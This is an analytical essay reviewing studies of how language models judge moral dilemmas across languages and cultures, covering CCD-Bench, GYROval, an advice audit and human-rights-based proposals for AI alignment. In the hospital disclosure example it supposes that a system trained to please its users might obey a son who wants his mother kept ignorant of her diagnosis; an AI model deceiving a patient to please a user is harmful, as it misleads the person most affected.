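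The leniency may have other explanations. The Chinese reasoning was about a quarter as long as the English in characters, and short reasoning tended to go with lenient verdicts. Some models also did not follow the instruction to reason in English. Among the six that nearly always followed it, the two effects were closer in size, with 5.17 points for the reasoning language and 3.54 for the story's language. The instruction to reason in Chinese also told the model to be "a native Chinese speaker who thinks exclusively in Chinese", which assigns it an identity as well as a language. In a small trial with 30 stories and three models, the researchers told the models to answer in Chinese but keep the moral standards they would apply in English, which removed 12 to 33 per cent of the reversals.

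### Prompt language against an explicit cultural framing

A larger study, *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025), varied identity and language separately. It put 63 questions from two international values surveys to ten models in eleven languages. Some prompts contained only the question, in the local language. Others included an instruction to reply from the perspective of, for example, an Egyptian or a Japanese person, either in that person's language or in English. Repeated runs produced 332,640 answers.

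Naming a nationality brought the answers closer to those of people in that country than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the nationality in English. The models could apparently use what they had learned about Egyptian values as well in English as in Arabic. This makes the identity in Li and colleagues' instruction look more important. But answering a survey differs from judging a dilemma, and their own trial suggests that identity explains only part of the effect.

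Neither method moved the models' answers very far. Whatever the prompt, the answers stayed closest to the values of four of the eleven countries: the Netherlands, Germany, the United States and Japan. Since Japan is one of the four, Western bias alone does not explain this. Models from American, European and Chinese companies gave similar answers, which were neutral on most topics and progressive on some, such as social tolerance.

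The prompts required a single number "without giving further explanations", so even a perfect match would not have explained the moral views behind the numbers. Responses in different languages may also be answers to different questions. *LLMs and Cultural Values* notes that the English survey asks about "having casual sex", while the Arabic version asks about sex outside a formal or marital relationship. The German version refers to frequently changing partners in fleeting relationships. Each translation draws distinctions that matter locally, so an Arabic speaker who condemns the act may be condemning something that the English question did not mention.

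### A remedy that supplies the reasons

Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *MET*, tried to improve the reasoning itself. They first built a better set of dilemmas, MCLASH, from 345 long English ones about matters such as medicine, business and government. A model adapted these for readers of Chinese, Hindi, Korean, Malay and Spanish, for example by changing Amazon to a Korean technology company, and native speakers corrected the results. MCLASH has 1,852 situations, each with descriptions of characters with different priorities. The task is to judge whether an action is acceptable from a given character's perspective, with "ambiguous" as a possible answer.

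In the method, MET, the model first chooses the most relevant of 37 "grounds", which include ethical theories, sources of moral authority and ways of handling uncertainty. It then reasons from them in the user's language. In a fuller version, MET-D, the researchers also train the model on its own earlier reasoning, keeping only examples that reached the right answer.

Prompting alone left one of three small models almost unchanged on MCLASH, helped another slightly and made the third worse. Training improved all three, by an average of 3.71 points on a 100-point scale that weights the three possible answers equally. The largest gain was 12.94 points, for one model in Malay. Training also made models far more likely to reason in the user's language, which lets users check the steps. The grounds account for only part of the improvement in the model that the researchers studied most closely.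 Its score rose from 58.8 to 61.4 when the trained version answered without grounds, and to 62.8 with them.

The right answer in this test follows from the character's stated priorities. If a Korean official is described as valuing forgiveness above punishment, the model has to apply that ranking. A higher score shows that the model follows a described person's values more accurately, which is useful, but not that it judges as Koreans would. The adaptation may also have removed some of the differences that matter most. Lee and colleagues told the adapting model to change names and events but preserve the human values at stake, so the Korean version has Korean companies but keeps the moral conflict of an English text.

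Lee and colleagues nevertheless interpret the results culturally. "Contractarianism", the theory that moral obligations rest on agreement, was among the grounds that helped most in Korean and Chinese. They say this is because Confucians understand obligations as mutually held relational contracts. Many Confucians would probably not recognise their tradition in this description. The man with the widowed mother never agreed to be her son, and his duty to her does not depend on terms they both accepted. Confucian duties do resemble contracts in running in both directions, but the tradition bases them on birth and reverence rather than agreement. Describing them as contracts is the same kind of mistake Frazer made when he took a rain dance for a failed technology.

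Another of the team's results counts against the cultural explanation. Training on Chinese improved the Korean score by only 0.8 points, and training on Korean slightly lowered the Chinese score. Korean and Hindi, which share a word order but no Confucian heritage, improved each other's scores by 2.1 points. If the benefits of training depend more on grammar than on culture, the success of one ground in two languages is weak evidence about Confucianism.

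### Whose categories do the sorting?

The same problem affects the main finding of *One Model, Many Morals*. The paper's ten theories come from a Western ethics syllabus: utilitarianism, deontology, virtue ethics, egoism, care ethics, social contract theory, rights, relativism, divine command and natural law. Filial piety and *dharma* are not on the list, so an explanation based on either would have to be scored as something else.

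The scoring model would often classify an appeal to *dharma* as deontology, which its instructions associate with Immanuel Kant. But Kant's duties bind every rational being alike, while much of *dharma* depends on who a person is. In the *Bhagavad Gita*, Krishna tells the warrior Arjuna that it is better to do one's own duty badly than another's well. Kant could hardly have agreed, but the scoring model might classify both views as deontology. The finding that a model reasons from duty in Hindi therefore doesn't show whether it used a Hindu idea, a Kantian one or just the word "should".

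A label such as "deontological" fails the recognition test if an account offers nothing else, because a learned Hindu would want to know which duty is meant and whose it is. It does little better on the new-case test, because it does not help anyone work out what a widow's son owes her, which depends on the content of the duty. The reverse test shows the imbalance most clearly, since the study measures how Kantian a Hindi explanation is but not how far an English one respects the duties of a person's station.

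Researchers would probably reply that any comparison needs a common measure. If Hindi explanations were sorted into Hindu categories and English ones into Kantian categories, nobody could say whether a model reasons differently in the two languages. Farid and colleagues make this defence modestly, calling their categories useful tools for comparison that "necessarily simplify complex, context-dependent moral traditions". They present their results as patterns in models' behaviour and don't claim that any community has a fixed moral outlook. Lee and colleagues can add that their list is open to new grounds, each of which needs only a heading and a description.

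Li and colleagues found that concerns drawn from moral foundations theory predicted the models' verdicts about as well in Chinese as in English (0.782 and 0.768, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). This shows that the categories still track something when the language changes, but not that they capture the reasons for the verdicts.

A common measure is needed, and Taylor would accept one, since a language of perspicuous contrast is itself a common language. He would object to a measure that one side supplies ready-made and the other cannot change. Li and colleagues did let theirs change in one respect. They noticed that "authority" worked differently in their two sets of dilemmas, because the Reddit posts were mostly about families and the Chinese dilemmas mostly about institutions. So they split "authority" in two, following the Confucian distinction between filial piety and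 loyalty to institutions, and applied both categories to both sets.

The split improved the predictions by only 0.004, and classifying filial piety under authority still leaves out the reverence that Confucius cared about. But this is the only case in these studies in which a distinction from another tradition changed the measure and researchers then used that distinction to describe quarrels among English-speaking families.

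## A test in which models choose among ten cultures' answers

Researchers can also write the possible answers in advance and record which one a model picks, so they don't have to sort its reasoning afterwards. *CCD-Bench* (Rahman and Salam, 2025) does this with 2,182 dilemmas about family, work, education, science, the arts, wellness and lifestyle. Each dilemma has ten unlabelled answers, one for each cluster of societies in GLOBE, an international study of culture and leadership. The model has to choose one and justify its choice.

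*An overview of the 2004 study* defines the nine dimensions on which GLOBE scores every society. Power distance, for example, is the extent to which a community accepts authority and status privileges. In-group collectivism is people's pride in and loyalty to their families or organisations. Future orientation covers planning and delayed gratification, and performance orientation is how much a community encourages improvement and excellence.

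Rahman and Salam took their questions from an earlier collection and had o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, write all the answers. For each cluster, o3 received GLOBE's results without the cluster's name and wrote one sentence of advice and one of reasons. One question the paper gives as culturally divisive is how people see the sharing of responsibilities within the family. An answer based on a cluster with low power distance might tell relatives to talk it over and divide the work equally, while one based on a more hierarchical cluster might leave the decision to the eldest, and the model being tested would be shown both as ordinary advice.

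Language models often favour an option because of its place in a list, so Rahman and Salam rotated the answers until each cluster's answer appeared first about as often as tenth. Most clusters' answers were still chosen slightly more often when listed first, but this hardly helped Nordic Europe, the most popular cluster. The order of the answers therefore does not explain the results.

### Which answers the models chose

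A model choosing at random would pick each cluster about 10 per cent of the time. The averages for the 17 models were as follows.

| Cluster | Share of choices (per cent) |
|---|---|
| Nordic Europe | 20.2 |
| Germanic Europe | 12.4 |
| Sub-Saharan Africa | 11.5 |
| Anglo | 11.3 |
| Latin Europe, Latin America, Southern Asia and Confucian Asia | 33.2 together, or 8.3 each on average |
| Middle East and North Africa | 5.8 |
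| Eastern Europe | 5.6 |

Every model chose the Nordic European answer most often, from 16.1 per cent of the time for Cohere's Command R to 30.6 per cent for Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet. The models tested included China's Qwen and DeepSeek, which resembled each other no more than they resembled American models. Nordic answers were also the most common choice in all seven subject areas, and their share was largest in questions about the family, at 23.9 per cent.

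Rahman and Salam's label for this outlook, "Western-centric", fits little beyond the top two places. The models chose Anglo answers only slightly more often than chance and marginally less often than Sub-Saharan African ones. If they had simply absorbed American values, they should have chosen Anglo answers much more often. They chose Eastern European answers least often overall, and Latin European answers least often on lifestyle questions. The Latin Europe cluster contains France, Italy, Spain, Portugal and Israel, according to the textbook chapter *Culture and Leadership*.

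The models may instead be choosing advice because it is egalitarian and avoids conflict. GLOBE's *Nordic Europe* gives Denmark, Finland and Sweden the lowest scores of any cluster on power distance, assertiveness and in-group collectivism. Advice based on those scores would sound much like a chatbot's usual manner. But GLOBE's *Germanic Europe* describes the second-place cluster (Germany, Austria, Switzerland and the Netherlands) as highly assertive and relatively unequal between the sexes. Both clusters have an above-average concern for the future, so a preference for planning ahead might explain both results better than a preference for equality.

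GLOBE asked people both how their society is and how it should be, and found that performance orientation was desirable everywhere and power distance undesirable everywhere. A model that avoids hierarchical advice may therefore be choosing what managers in Egypt and Poland also want. The distinction also matters for the Nordic answers, because Nordic respondents reported weak family and group loyalty but wanted much more of it. Rahman and Salam describe o3's input only as anonymised GLOBE results, so it is unclear whether the answers reflect how respondents said their societies are or how they said they should be.

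Comparing each answer's share with 10 per cent can mislead when several answers have the same outlook. Suppose that seven of the ten answers put the family first and three put equality first. A model with no preference between these outlooks might choose each of them half the time. Each family answer would then get about 7 per cent and each equality answer about 17 per cent, so the model would look biased towards equality. Rahman and Salam reduced this problem by requiring the ten answers to differ in meaning. But such answers can still share an outlook, and several of the less popular clusters may have similar profiles.

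Comparing the models with people would help more than a better calculation of chance. Nobody gave people in the 62 societies the same choices, so readers in Lagos or Warsaw might also have picked the Nordic answer most often. Readers in Wu and Piper's study often preferred a model's moral to one from their own country. If people taking this test also preferred another culture's answer, the test would have measured which answers people find agreeable.

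### Many dimensions, similar reasons

The models' justifications look more pluralistic than their choices. Rahman and Salam asked the models to refer to GLOBE's dimensions, and 87.9 per cent of the justifications cited at least two. The figure ranged from 68.6 per cent for Meta's Llama 4 Maverick to 98.6 per cent for Claude 4 Sonnet.

Rahman and Salam call this pluralism superficial because the same few combinations of dimensions recurred. Nine dimensions make 36 possible pairs, but six pairs accounted for 86 per cent of the justifications that cited more than one dimension. The pair of future orientation and performance orientation, which they paraphrase as "long-term planning to achieve goals", accounted for 20.6 per cent.

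Citing many dimensions also did not go with choosing from many cultures. Rahman and Salam measured the spread of a model's choices by their entropy,

H = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c,

where p_c is the share of choices that went to cluster c. The entropy is 0 if a model always picks the same cluster and about 3.32 if it picks all ten equally often. Command R had the highest value, 3.28, but cited two or more dimensions in only 78.5 per cent of its justifications. Claude 4 Sonnet cited several dimensions almost every time and still chose Nordic answers three times as often as chance would predict. Across all the models, the correlation between the two measures was slightly negative, at −0.22.

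The paper is inconsistent about how often the models cited each dimension. According to the abstract, models rarely based their choices on assertiveness or gender egalitarianism ("both < 3%"), but in the body, 5.2 per cent of justifications mention assertiveness and 5.7 per cent mention gender egalitarianism. The lower figures, 2.6 and 2.7 per cent, are these dimensions' shares of all the mentions in pairs. Both dimensions are rare by either calculation, but the second gives figures about half as large because a justification that cites two dimensions counts twice in it and only once in the first.

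The abstract also emphasises future and performance orientation, although in-group collectivism was cited most often, at 38.2 per cent. This is odd for models that prefer Nordic answers, since GLOBE ranks Nordic societies last for in-group collectivism as practised. Either the models often chose answers for reasons unrelated to the Nordic profile, or the Nordic answers o3 wrote reflect the family loyalty Nordic respondents said they wanted.

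Rahman and Salam compare these rates with a chance level of 11 per cent, or one in nine, which assumes that each justification cites one dimension. Most cite at least two, so the chance level is at least 21 per cent, and the popular dimensions are less than twice as common as chance would predict, not three times.

### Ten cultures in one vocabulary

The test describes every culture in the same vocabulary before any model chooses. GLOBE's researchers developed the nine dimensions, o3 turned scores on them into advice, and the models then used them to justify their choices. GLOBE based its scores on surveys of over 17,000 middle managers. They worked in finance, food processing and telecommunications, according to *Societal Culture and Industrial Sector Influences on Organizational Culture* (2003). The study was meant to explain what people in different societies expect of their leaders, and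 it may do that well, but a bank manager's view of how people in his country behave is weak evidence of what Islam or Buddhism teaches about the duties of children.

The clusters do not correspond to moral traditions either. Southern Asia, for example, combines India, Iran, Thailand and the Philippines, which have Hindu, Shia, Buddhist and Catholic majorities respectively. Confucian Asia is named after a tradition, but none of its nine scores comes from the *Analects*. Filial piety would appear mainly as in-group collectivism, which also covers a salesman's pride in his company. The man with the widowed mother could learn from such a profile that family loyalty matters a great deal in China, but not that feeding a parent is different from revering her.

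Rahman and Salam used a program to compare the answers' wording and send near-duplicates back to o3. They dropped 22 questions because the answers remained too similar. A human annotator then reviewed every set of answers to confirm that each one would seem reasonable within its cluster, did not name that cluster and differed in meaning from the other nine. They dropped no questions at that stage.

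These checks make it unlikely that many of the 21,820 answers were absurd or repetitive. But the first catches only similar wording, and the second relies on one reader to judge what would seem reasonable in ten regions of the world. An answer can also be reasonable in Egypt without being one Egyptians would give, or without containing the reasons they would find important. The recognition test would need informed readers from each region.

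CCD-Bench does better on the reverse test than the studies in the previous section. It includes Anglo and Nordic answers among ten possible responses to a question every society faces, and doesn't label them as normal. In this way it resembles Taylor's language of contrast. But its terms differ from Taylor's because they come from organisational psychology and no culture's reply can change them. o3 also used only scores, much as Taylor's historian skips the theology.

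Rahman and Salam's recommendation would suit Taylor better than their test does. They want models to offer several answers, explain the trade-offs and name the values behind each, so that users can decide which apply to them.

### An audit of personal advice

People don't usually give a chatbot ten answers to choose from. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested the advice that three newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, write on their own. The audit used ten dilemmas and users from ten countries. In one dilemma, an eldest child has a career opportunity abroad, while ageing parents say they will manage but are visibly struggling. Prompts were in English or the user's language, with or without a sentence such as "I am from India".

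Two other AI models scored each of the 840 replies from 1, strongly collectivist, to 5, strongly individualist. Jeripity Venkata then subtracted a score for the country, taken from the World Values Survey and converted to the same scale:

gap = score of the advice − score of the country.

The average gap was +0.76, which Jeripity Venkata interprets to mean that the models' advice was more individualist than local values. The gap was largest for Nigeria, at +1.85, and negative only for Japan, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that models push most users towards individualism but reflect an outdated picture of the Japanese as group-minded.

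The country scores appear to come from the wrong survey questions. The audit uses question 45 of the World Values Survey for attitudes to divorce, but that question is about whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing. Questions 71 and 75, which the audit uses for deference to authority and gender roles, are about confidence in the government and in universities. Question 31, which it uses for obedience, is about whether men make better business executives than women. Only the audit's fifth question, on the importance of religion, matches its label.

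The scores suggest that this is more than a labelling mistake. On question 71, China is at the collectivist extreme and Mexico at the individualist extreme, which makes sense for trust in government, since Chinese respondents report very high trust and Mexicans very little. The audit's gap for a wife whose husband wants her to give up her job therefore seems to measure the difference between the advice and her compatriots' trust in universities. The audit did not use question 38, on whether adult children have a duty to provide long-term care for their parents, which fits the eldest child's dilemma much better.

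The scale also limits the possible gaps. Japan's score is 5.00 on four of the ten dilemmas, and no advice can score above 5, so the gap on those four can never be positive. Nigeria's score is 1.00 on both marriage dilemmas, and no advice can score below 1, so the gap there can never be negative. The method therefore produces part of the contrast between the two countries, and the theory about outdated stereotypes has little support.

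The advice scores don't depend on the survey and are more informative. When users wrote in their own language and named their country, the advice averaged 4.15 for Germans, 3.77 for Nigerians and 2.93 for Indians, where 3 means balanced. Naming the country made the advice less individualist for seven of the nine countries where the audit tried both versions, and slightly more individualist for Brazil and Germany. The models evidently adjust to what users tell them about themselves. When the country was named, writing in the local language instead of English made Claude's advice slightly more collectivist and Gemini's more individualist.

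One of the AI judges also rated how strongly the replies promoted personal autonomy, and all three models averaged between 4.4 and 4.6 out of 5. This is better evidence of a dominant moral vocabulary than the gaps are, because it concerns how the models discuss a problem in every country. The judges were given each user's country, though, and their own stereotypes may have influenced the ratings. Jeripity Venkata also acknowledges that the judges may share the tested models' bias.

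The dilemmas lend themselves to individualist advice. The young wife does not want to give up her career, and a student hates the degree their parents chose. A Confucian teacher might also take these feelings seriously. People who ask a chatbot about a family conflict have often begun to doubt what their family expects, so advice that differs from the national average may suit them.

### How stable the scores are

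Scores of this kind mean little if they depend on how a question is phrased. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues, 2026) examined their stability with 224 short scenarios, each offering two defensible choices. One set of scenarios contrasts sacred with secular values, and the other contrasts obedient with "emancipative" values. These are the two axes of a map of world cultures based on the World Values Survey. A model's score is the share of its choices on the secular or emancipative side. Twenty models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, took the test in English, and eleven repeated it in Russian.

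Across both axes, the models chose the secular or emancipative side 79.7 per cent of the time when they judged someone else's behaviour, 66.9 per cent when they gave advice, 61.9 per cent when they chose on a person's behalf and 57.3 per cent when they acted as an agent. So a model might approve of a daughter who defies her parents and still act more cautiously when it handles her affairs. The role affected some models far more than others. On the emancipative axis, DeepSeek v3.2 varied by 7 points between roles and the Russian model GigaChat 2 Max by 46. The subject of the scenario mattered almost as much as the role, with the models choosing the secular or emancipative side in 75.6 per cent of family scenarios and 54.9 per cent of scientific ones.

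Didenko and colleagues argue that comparisons between models are safer than the scores themselves. They ranked the models separately in each role and measured how well the rankings agreed, using a coefficient called Kendall's W. Without a correction for ties, it is

W = 12S / (m²(n³ − n)),

where m is the number of rankings, n is the number of models and S measures how far the models' rank totals spread around their average. It equals 1 when all the rankings are identical and averages 1/m when they are random. Across the four roles, W was 0.74 on the emancipative axis and 0.51 on the sacred–secular one, compared with 0.25 for random rankings. Claude Sonnet 4.5 came first or second in every role, but one model in the middle of the field moved from nineteenth place to fourth. Switching to Russian changed the rankings much less than switching roles.

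These results don't show whether the scores would hold if the prompts were reworded. Didenko and colleagues used one prompt template and did not paraphrase it, although they call the method "robust against incidental variations in prompt formulation". They also cite earlier work in which different prompt wordings produced rankings that matched poorly on 10 of 25 tasks. They did not vary the order of the two choices in the main test either. Where they could identify the secular or emancipative choice by its wording, it came second 91.5 per cent of the time, so a model that tends to pick the second option would look more emancipative than it is. CCD-Bench controls for option order much better, but Rahman and Salam did not test other wordings either.

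GYROval's terms also favour one side more openly than GLOBE's do. Most people who use the word "emancipative" mean it as praise, and a son who stays with his mother out of reverence would probably not call himself "obedient". Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that their axes order societies in a way that can be contested. They also point out that scores on the cultural frameworks most common in such tests cannot be translated from one framework to another.

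## Human rights as a shared vocabulary for AI

An AI system that serves people from many traditions still has to act, and people can only argue about its conduct if they have some terms in common. Human rights are the best-known candidate for shared terms that could replace one-sided categories. The case for them is serious because it doesn't assume that rights describe every tradition well.

Much of the reasoning comes from *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020) by Gabriel, a philosopher at the AI company DeepMind. Gabriel argues that even if someone found the true moral theory, other people would still hold reasonable beliefs that conflict with it, and evidence and argument would probably not win them over. Building the theory into a powerful technology would therefore impose it on them. Gabriel concludes that developers should look for fair principles that people could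 endorse on reflection even though they disagree about morality.

He doesn't think we can derive these principles from people's choices, because people sometimes want things that harm themselves or others, and people who have long been deprived may come to expect little. He also doubts that developers could simply follow each society's own conception of justice. Some oppressive practices have wide support, decent societies still come into conflict, and parts of a global technology's design stay the same wherever people use it, as with the internet.

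Gabriel draws on the American political philosopher John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people accept the same principles for different and even incompatible reasons. One person may oppose torture because human life is sacred, another because the state owes its citizens protection, and a third because torture causes suffering. None of them has to accept the others' reasons. Gabriel thinks human rights may have this kind of support, since scholars have found justifications for them in African, Islamic, Western and Confucian thought.

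The idea is older than Rawls's term for it. While the United Nations was drafting the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, UNESCO surveyed opinion on the subject and reported a consensus on general principles, according to *Introduction for Letters to the Contrary*. The French Catholic philosopher Jacques Maritain wrote the introduction to the resulting 1949 volume. He was certain that only his own justification of human rights was true, but he could agree on practical matters with people equally certain of theirs.

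Prabhakaran, Mitchell and colleagues, including Gabriel, develop the proposal in *A Human Rights-Based Approach to Responsible AI* (2022). They object that Western researchers build their own values into global systems without saying so, which leaves other people little chance to contest them. They argue that an explicit commitment to human rights would give people something to contest, give engineers and campaigners a common language, and shift attention from a model's statistical properties to the people it may harm.

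### Agreeing on conduct without sharing reasons

The proposal escapes the charge of ethnocentrism only if it separates deciding how an AI system may act from understanding what each tradition means. Human rights can provide the vocabulary for the first task, but the system need not use it for the second. For example, developers could forbid a chatbot to help a government persecute a religious minority, and justify the rule by the right to freedom of religion. The chatbot could still explain the minority's faith in the believers' own terms.

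Taylor (1996), in *Conditions of an Unforced Consensus on Human Rights*, similarly distinguishes norms of conduct from the beliefs that justify them. One of his examples is Thailand, where reformers have tried to base rights on Buddhism. As the philosopher Tim Connolly explains, Taylor saw promise in the belief that individuals must take responsibility for their own enlightenment, and in the doctrine of non-violence, which forbids coercing others. A Thai reformer and a French lawyer might agree on what the police may do to a prisoner but share few reasons for it. Taylor hoped for agreement on norms together with "a profound sense of difference" in ideals when he presented the idea at a workshop, according to the Carnegie Council's *A Proposal for an "Unforced Consensus"* (1996).

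But Taylor does not think the language of rights is a neutral way to state a norm. Many societies hold that killing is wrong. Speaking of *my* right to life adds that the protection belongs to me, almost as property. I have a part in enforcing it, and in principle I can waive it. (This is why John Locke had to call some rights "inalienable".) In the West, this legal form developed together with a philosophy that puts individuals and their consent first. Taylor suspects that both would have to change before the whole world could accept them.

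### A family that does not want a patient told

Suppose an elderly woman has incurable cancer. Her hospital runs an AI system that answers patients' questions about their results, and her son asks it not to tell her the diagnosis.

In the language of rights, the mother has a claim to the information because it concerns her, and her son cannot give up that claim for her. The Council of Europe's 1997 convention on human rights and biomedicine gives people a right to information about their health and protects their wish not to know. The system could therefore ask the mother how much she wants to hear, and whether she would like the doctors to speak to her son instead. If she would, the son gets what he asked for. If she asks directly whether she is dying, the system must not deceive her.

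Rights language covers a good deal here, since the mother may want to make peace with her sister and the son may have motives he hasn't mentioned, such as an inheritance. It also protects someone who is absent from the conversation. Jeripity Venkata's audit includes a patient whose family says that questioning a doctor is inappropriate, but that patient is the one asking for advice. In this case the user is the son, and a system trained to please its users might do as he says.

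However, the language of rights leaves out most of what the son thinks he is doing. In a family-centred tradition, a family may bear bad news on behalf of a sick member. The son believes he has a duty to spare his mother, whether or not she authorises it. If the system treats his silence as something she permits by waiving a right, it presents a duty he was born with as a task she has delegated. Describing Confucian duties as contracts is a similar mistake.

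Even carefully asking her how much she wants to know suggests that the news is bad. From the son's point of view, the system has already done part of the harm he wanted to prevent.

Informed adherents of a family-centred tradition might therefore accept this procedure as a compromise but deny that it describes their view, so it would fail the recognition test. They would also disagree among themselves. Confucians value sincerity as well as filial piety, and a daughter might argue that reverence requires giving her mother time to put her affairs in order. The mother may also belong to the tradition and still want to know.

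The new-case test gives a mixed result too. Suppose the son only wants the system to wait two weeks, until his niece's wedding. Rights language shows that waiting withholds, for a time, something that belongs to the mother, and that she could object. But it doesn't explain why the wedding matters, which depends on what it means for her to attend as the head of the family rather than as a dying woman the guests pity.

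The system could use both vocabularies by refusing to promise the son that it will deceive his mother, while acknowledging that he wants to bear this burden for her and asking whether he would like to be there when the doctors speak to her. He might recognise himself in that reply and still think the decision wrong. To pass the reverse test, the system would also have to tell him that treating a diagnosis as the patient's own property is one view among others. The distinction between acting and understanding therefore works fairly well for what the system tells the son. It helps much less in deciding whether to ask the mother anything, because either choice follows one side's norm over the other's.

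Taylor expected such difficulties. He regards agreement on norms as a beginning, which will remain fragile unless each side comes to understand what motivates the other. People have to keep applying the norms together, which is hard if they find each other's reasons ridiculous.

### Whether rights belong to one culture

Prabhakaran and colleagues accept that the modern doctrine of human rights has a particular history but deny that it therefore belongs to the West. The committee that drafted the Universal Declaration included members from China, Chile, India, Lebanon and the Soviet Union. Anti-colonial and indigenous movements have since used human rights against Western states. Prabhakaran and colleagues also follow the political scientist Jack Donnelly, who calls human rights "relatively" universal because they respond to threats to human dignity that modern institutions now pose almost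 everywhere.

This is a good reply to anyone who says that non-Western people cannot make the language their own. It doesn't show that they would choose it for every moral question, and the team doesn't claim that they would. Respect for human rights is "necessary but not sufficient" for ethical AI, on their view, and some goods may not fit the language of rights at all. (The fact that GPT-3's summaries preserved United Nations texts comparatively well adds little, since the model had read so much similar English.)

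Gabriel has doubts too. Rights against interference have wide support but give little guidance about what a system should try to achieve. Rights to goods such as health care are more useful for this but have less support. Human rights also mainly govern how states treat individuals, so it isn't obvious what they require of a chatbot. Gabriel then considers whether published codes of AI ethics could be a source of consensus. A review of 84 documents found that they were converging on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but they differed on what the principles meant, and few of the documents came from Africa, Central Asia, or South and Central America. Gabriel concludes that talk of an overlapping consensus on AI "may be premature".

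Developers could avoid the legal form of rights by appealing directly to goods that many cultures value. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests several, including bodily and psychological safety, relationships and the exercise of agency. But in the dying woman's case, her son wants to protect her psychological safety and her doctors want to protect her agency, so a list containing both does not tell the system what to do. *Positive Alignment* acknowledges that when values are fundamentally opposed, designers have to make a moral choice.

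### Whether a thin minimum is really thin

A more radical objection is that people of different cultures share no moral minimum. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) starts from the many standards for how to behave with friends, at work or among strangers. Among strangers, these standards are norms, which communities create and maintain through patterns of approval and disapproval. On this theory, a society can last without shared values if its laws, courts and manners keep conflicts under control.

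The team draws on the American political philosopher Michael Walzer, who distinguished thick moralities, each rich in the details of a particular culture, from the thin morality that different cultures might share. People do not experience their own morality as a thin core with local additions, and they may feel a breach of a purely local rule as strongly as a breach of one that everyone accepts.

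Leibo and colleagues' most provocative example is the goal of stopping AI from killing everyone. It looks thin enough for everyone to accept, yet it is controversial. They say the real argument is about whether to devote money and attention to this danger now or to other needs, such as caring for the sick. Many people also distrust the long chains of hypothetical reasoning that support the goal. The goal therefore turns out to be part of one subculture's thick morality.

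The example shows that people disagree about priorities, but it hardly shows that they disagree about whether killing everyone would be wrong. An overlapping consensus on a prohibition only requires agreement that the act is wrong. The objection has more force against a whole list of rights, because rights conflict and cost money, and someone has to rank them. The United States and China can both praise human rights while meaning rather different things by them. The United States has never ratified the United Nations covenant on economic, social and cultural rights, and China has never ratified the one on civil and political rights.

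Leibo and colleagues want developers to adapt systems to particular communities and settings, since a single standard for everyone may please no one. This would work well for a comedy writer and a schoolteacher, who can use different chatbots, but less well in the hospital, where a mother and son need one decision. A theory of what communities find appropriate also doesn't give anyone grounds to condemn those communities. The team admits that slaveholding societies once considered slavery appropriate. Defenders of human rights want a standard that would have condemned slavery even then.

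### Values that arise between cultures

*Toward a Cultural Co-Genesis of AI Ethics* (Younas, 2025) rejects the opposition between universal and local values that both sides of this dispute seem to accept. Under "cultural co-genesis", values arise through encounters between cultures, so no culture starts with a complete set. On this view, people from different traditions should help write the principles for AI from the outset. For example, a principle of fairness might combine ideas of fair distribution with Confucian harmony and Indigenous reciprocity.

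Non-violent resistance is a good example of such a process, though Younas does not mention it. Gandhi developed it partly from *ahimsa*, the Indian doctrine of non-harm, and Martin Luther King combined it with Christian teaching in the American civil rights movement. Protesters in the Philippines and Czechoslovakia later used it. It would now be odd to ask whether the practice is Indian or universal.

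The evidence that such dialogue is already happening in AI ethics is weaker. Younas examined a database of more than 100 sets of AI principles from around the world and identified ten recurring themes, such as transparency, safety and human dignity. Younas also notes that many of the documents refer to one another, and takes this as a sign of dialogue. But the shared themes could also result from organisations copying a few prestigious documents. To tell dialogue from copying, researchers would need to find cases in which an idea from one tradition changed what another meant by fairness or dignity.

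Co-genesis gives people a reason to treat any list of rights as unfinished. But Younas offers it as an orientation, not a procedure, so the hospital cannot use it to decide what its system should do now.

### A universal threshold with local norms

*Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (Yaacov, 2025) proposes a design, not yet built, that would give a system both fixed limits and local flexibility. At the universal level, developers would train a language model on works of moral philosophy, leaving out those that accept relativism. They would also train it on cases in which a respectable principle leads to an indefensible result. For example, a simple form of utilitarianism might recommend killing one person and using the organs to save five. From this training, the model should learn a "moral threshold" that excludes unacceptable arguments.

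At the local level, the model would learn from a community's religious texts, customs and professional codes, and from its members' choices. A country could rank merit above equality, or a city with little crime could rank privacy above security. The model would reject a preference for discriminating against a religious minority, however popular it was. In the dying woman's case, the design might let hospitals in different countries follow different customs about disclosure, as long as they all stayed above the threshold.

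The outcome then depends on where the threshold lies, and Yaacov's examples show how hard it is to keep it minimal. Yaacov would exclude a refusal to sacrifice one person to save a million, even though a major ethical theory supports that refusal. Catholic teaching forbids the deliberate killing of an innocent person without exception, so this threshold could exclude part of a tradition with over a billion members. It might also conflict with the right to life as many lawyers understand it.

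The threshold also filters arguments, whereas the human rights proposal mainly limits conduct. A system limited only in its conduct could study a view it must not act on and explain why people hold it. If the threshold keeps an argument out of the system's deliberation, the system has less chance to understand the people who make it. Yaacov's design therefore weakens the separation between acting and understanding that the case for a shared vocabulary depends on.

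Somebody also has to interpret the threshold. Yaacov leaves open whether experts or ordinary people should guide the local learning and which books belong in the universal training. With human rights, judges do most of the interpreting. As *Dictatorship of the obscure* explains, fundamental rights are so abstract that many questions about applying them remain open, and courts have developed rights the texts do not mention. The European Court of Human Rights also leaves states some room to apply rights in their own way, which resembles Yaacov's combination of levels. But its judges publish their reasons, and lawyers can challenge those reasons in later cases.

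When a chatbot applies a right in conversation, the model interprets that right. Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, tested how consistently models do this. They used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to write 144 scenarios in which a government restricts one of 24 rights, then presented each scenario to eleven models in eight languages. GPT-4.1 also scored the replies from 1 (strongly rejects the restriction) to 5 (strongly endorses it).

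Most models accepted restrictions more readily in Chinese and Hindi than in English. GPT-3.5, an old model, was the most extreme, averaging 2.82 in Spanish and 4.6 in Hindi. The models also accepted limits on economic, social and cultural rights more readily than limits on civil and political ones, so they ranked the two groups of rights without being asked to. Telling the models to defend either individual rights or government authority changed the scores substantially.

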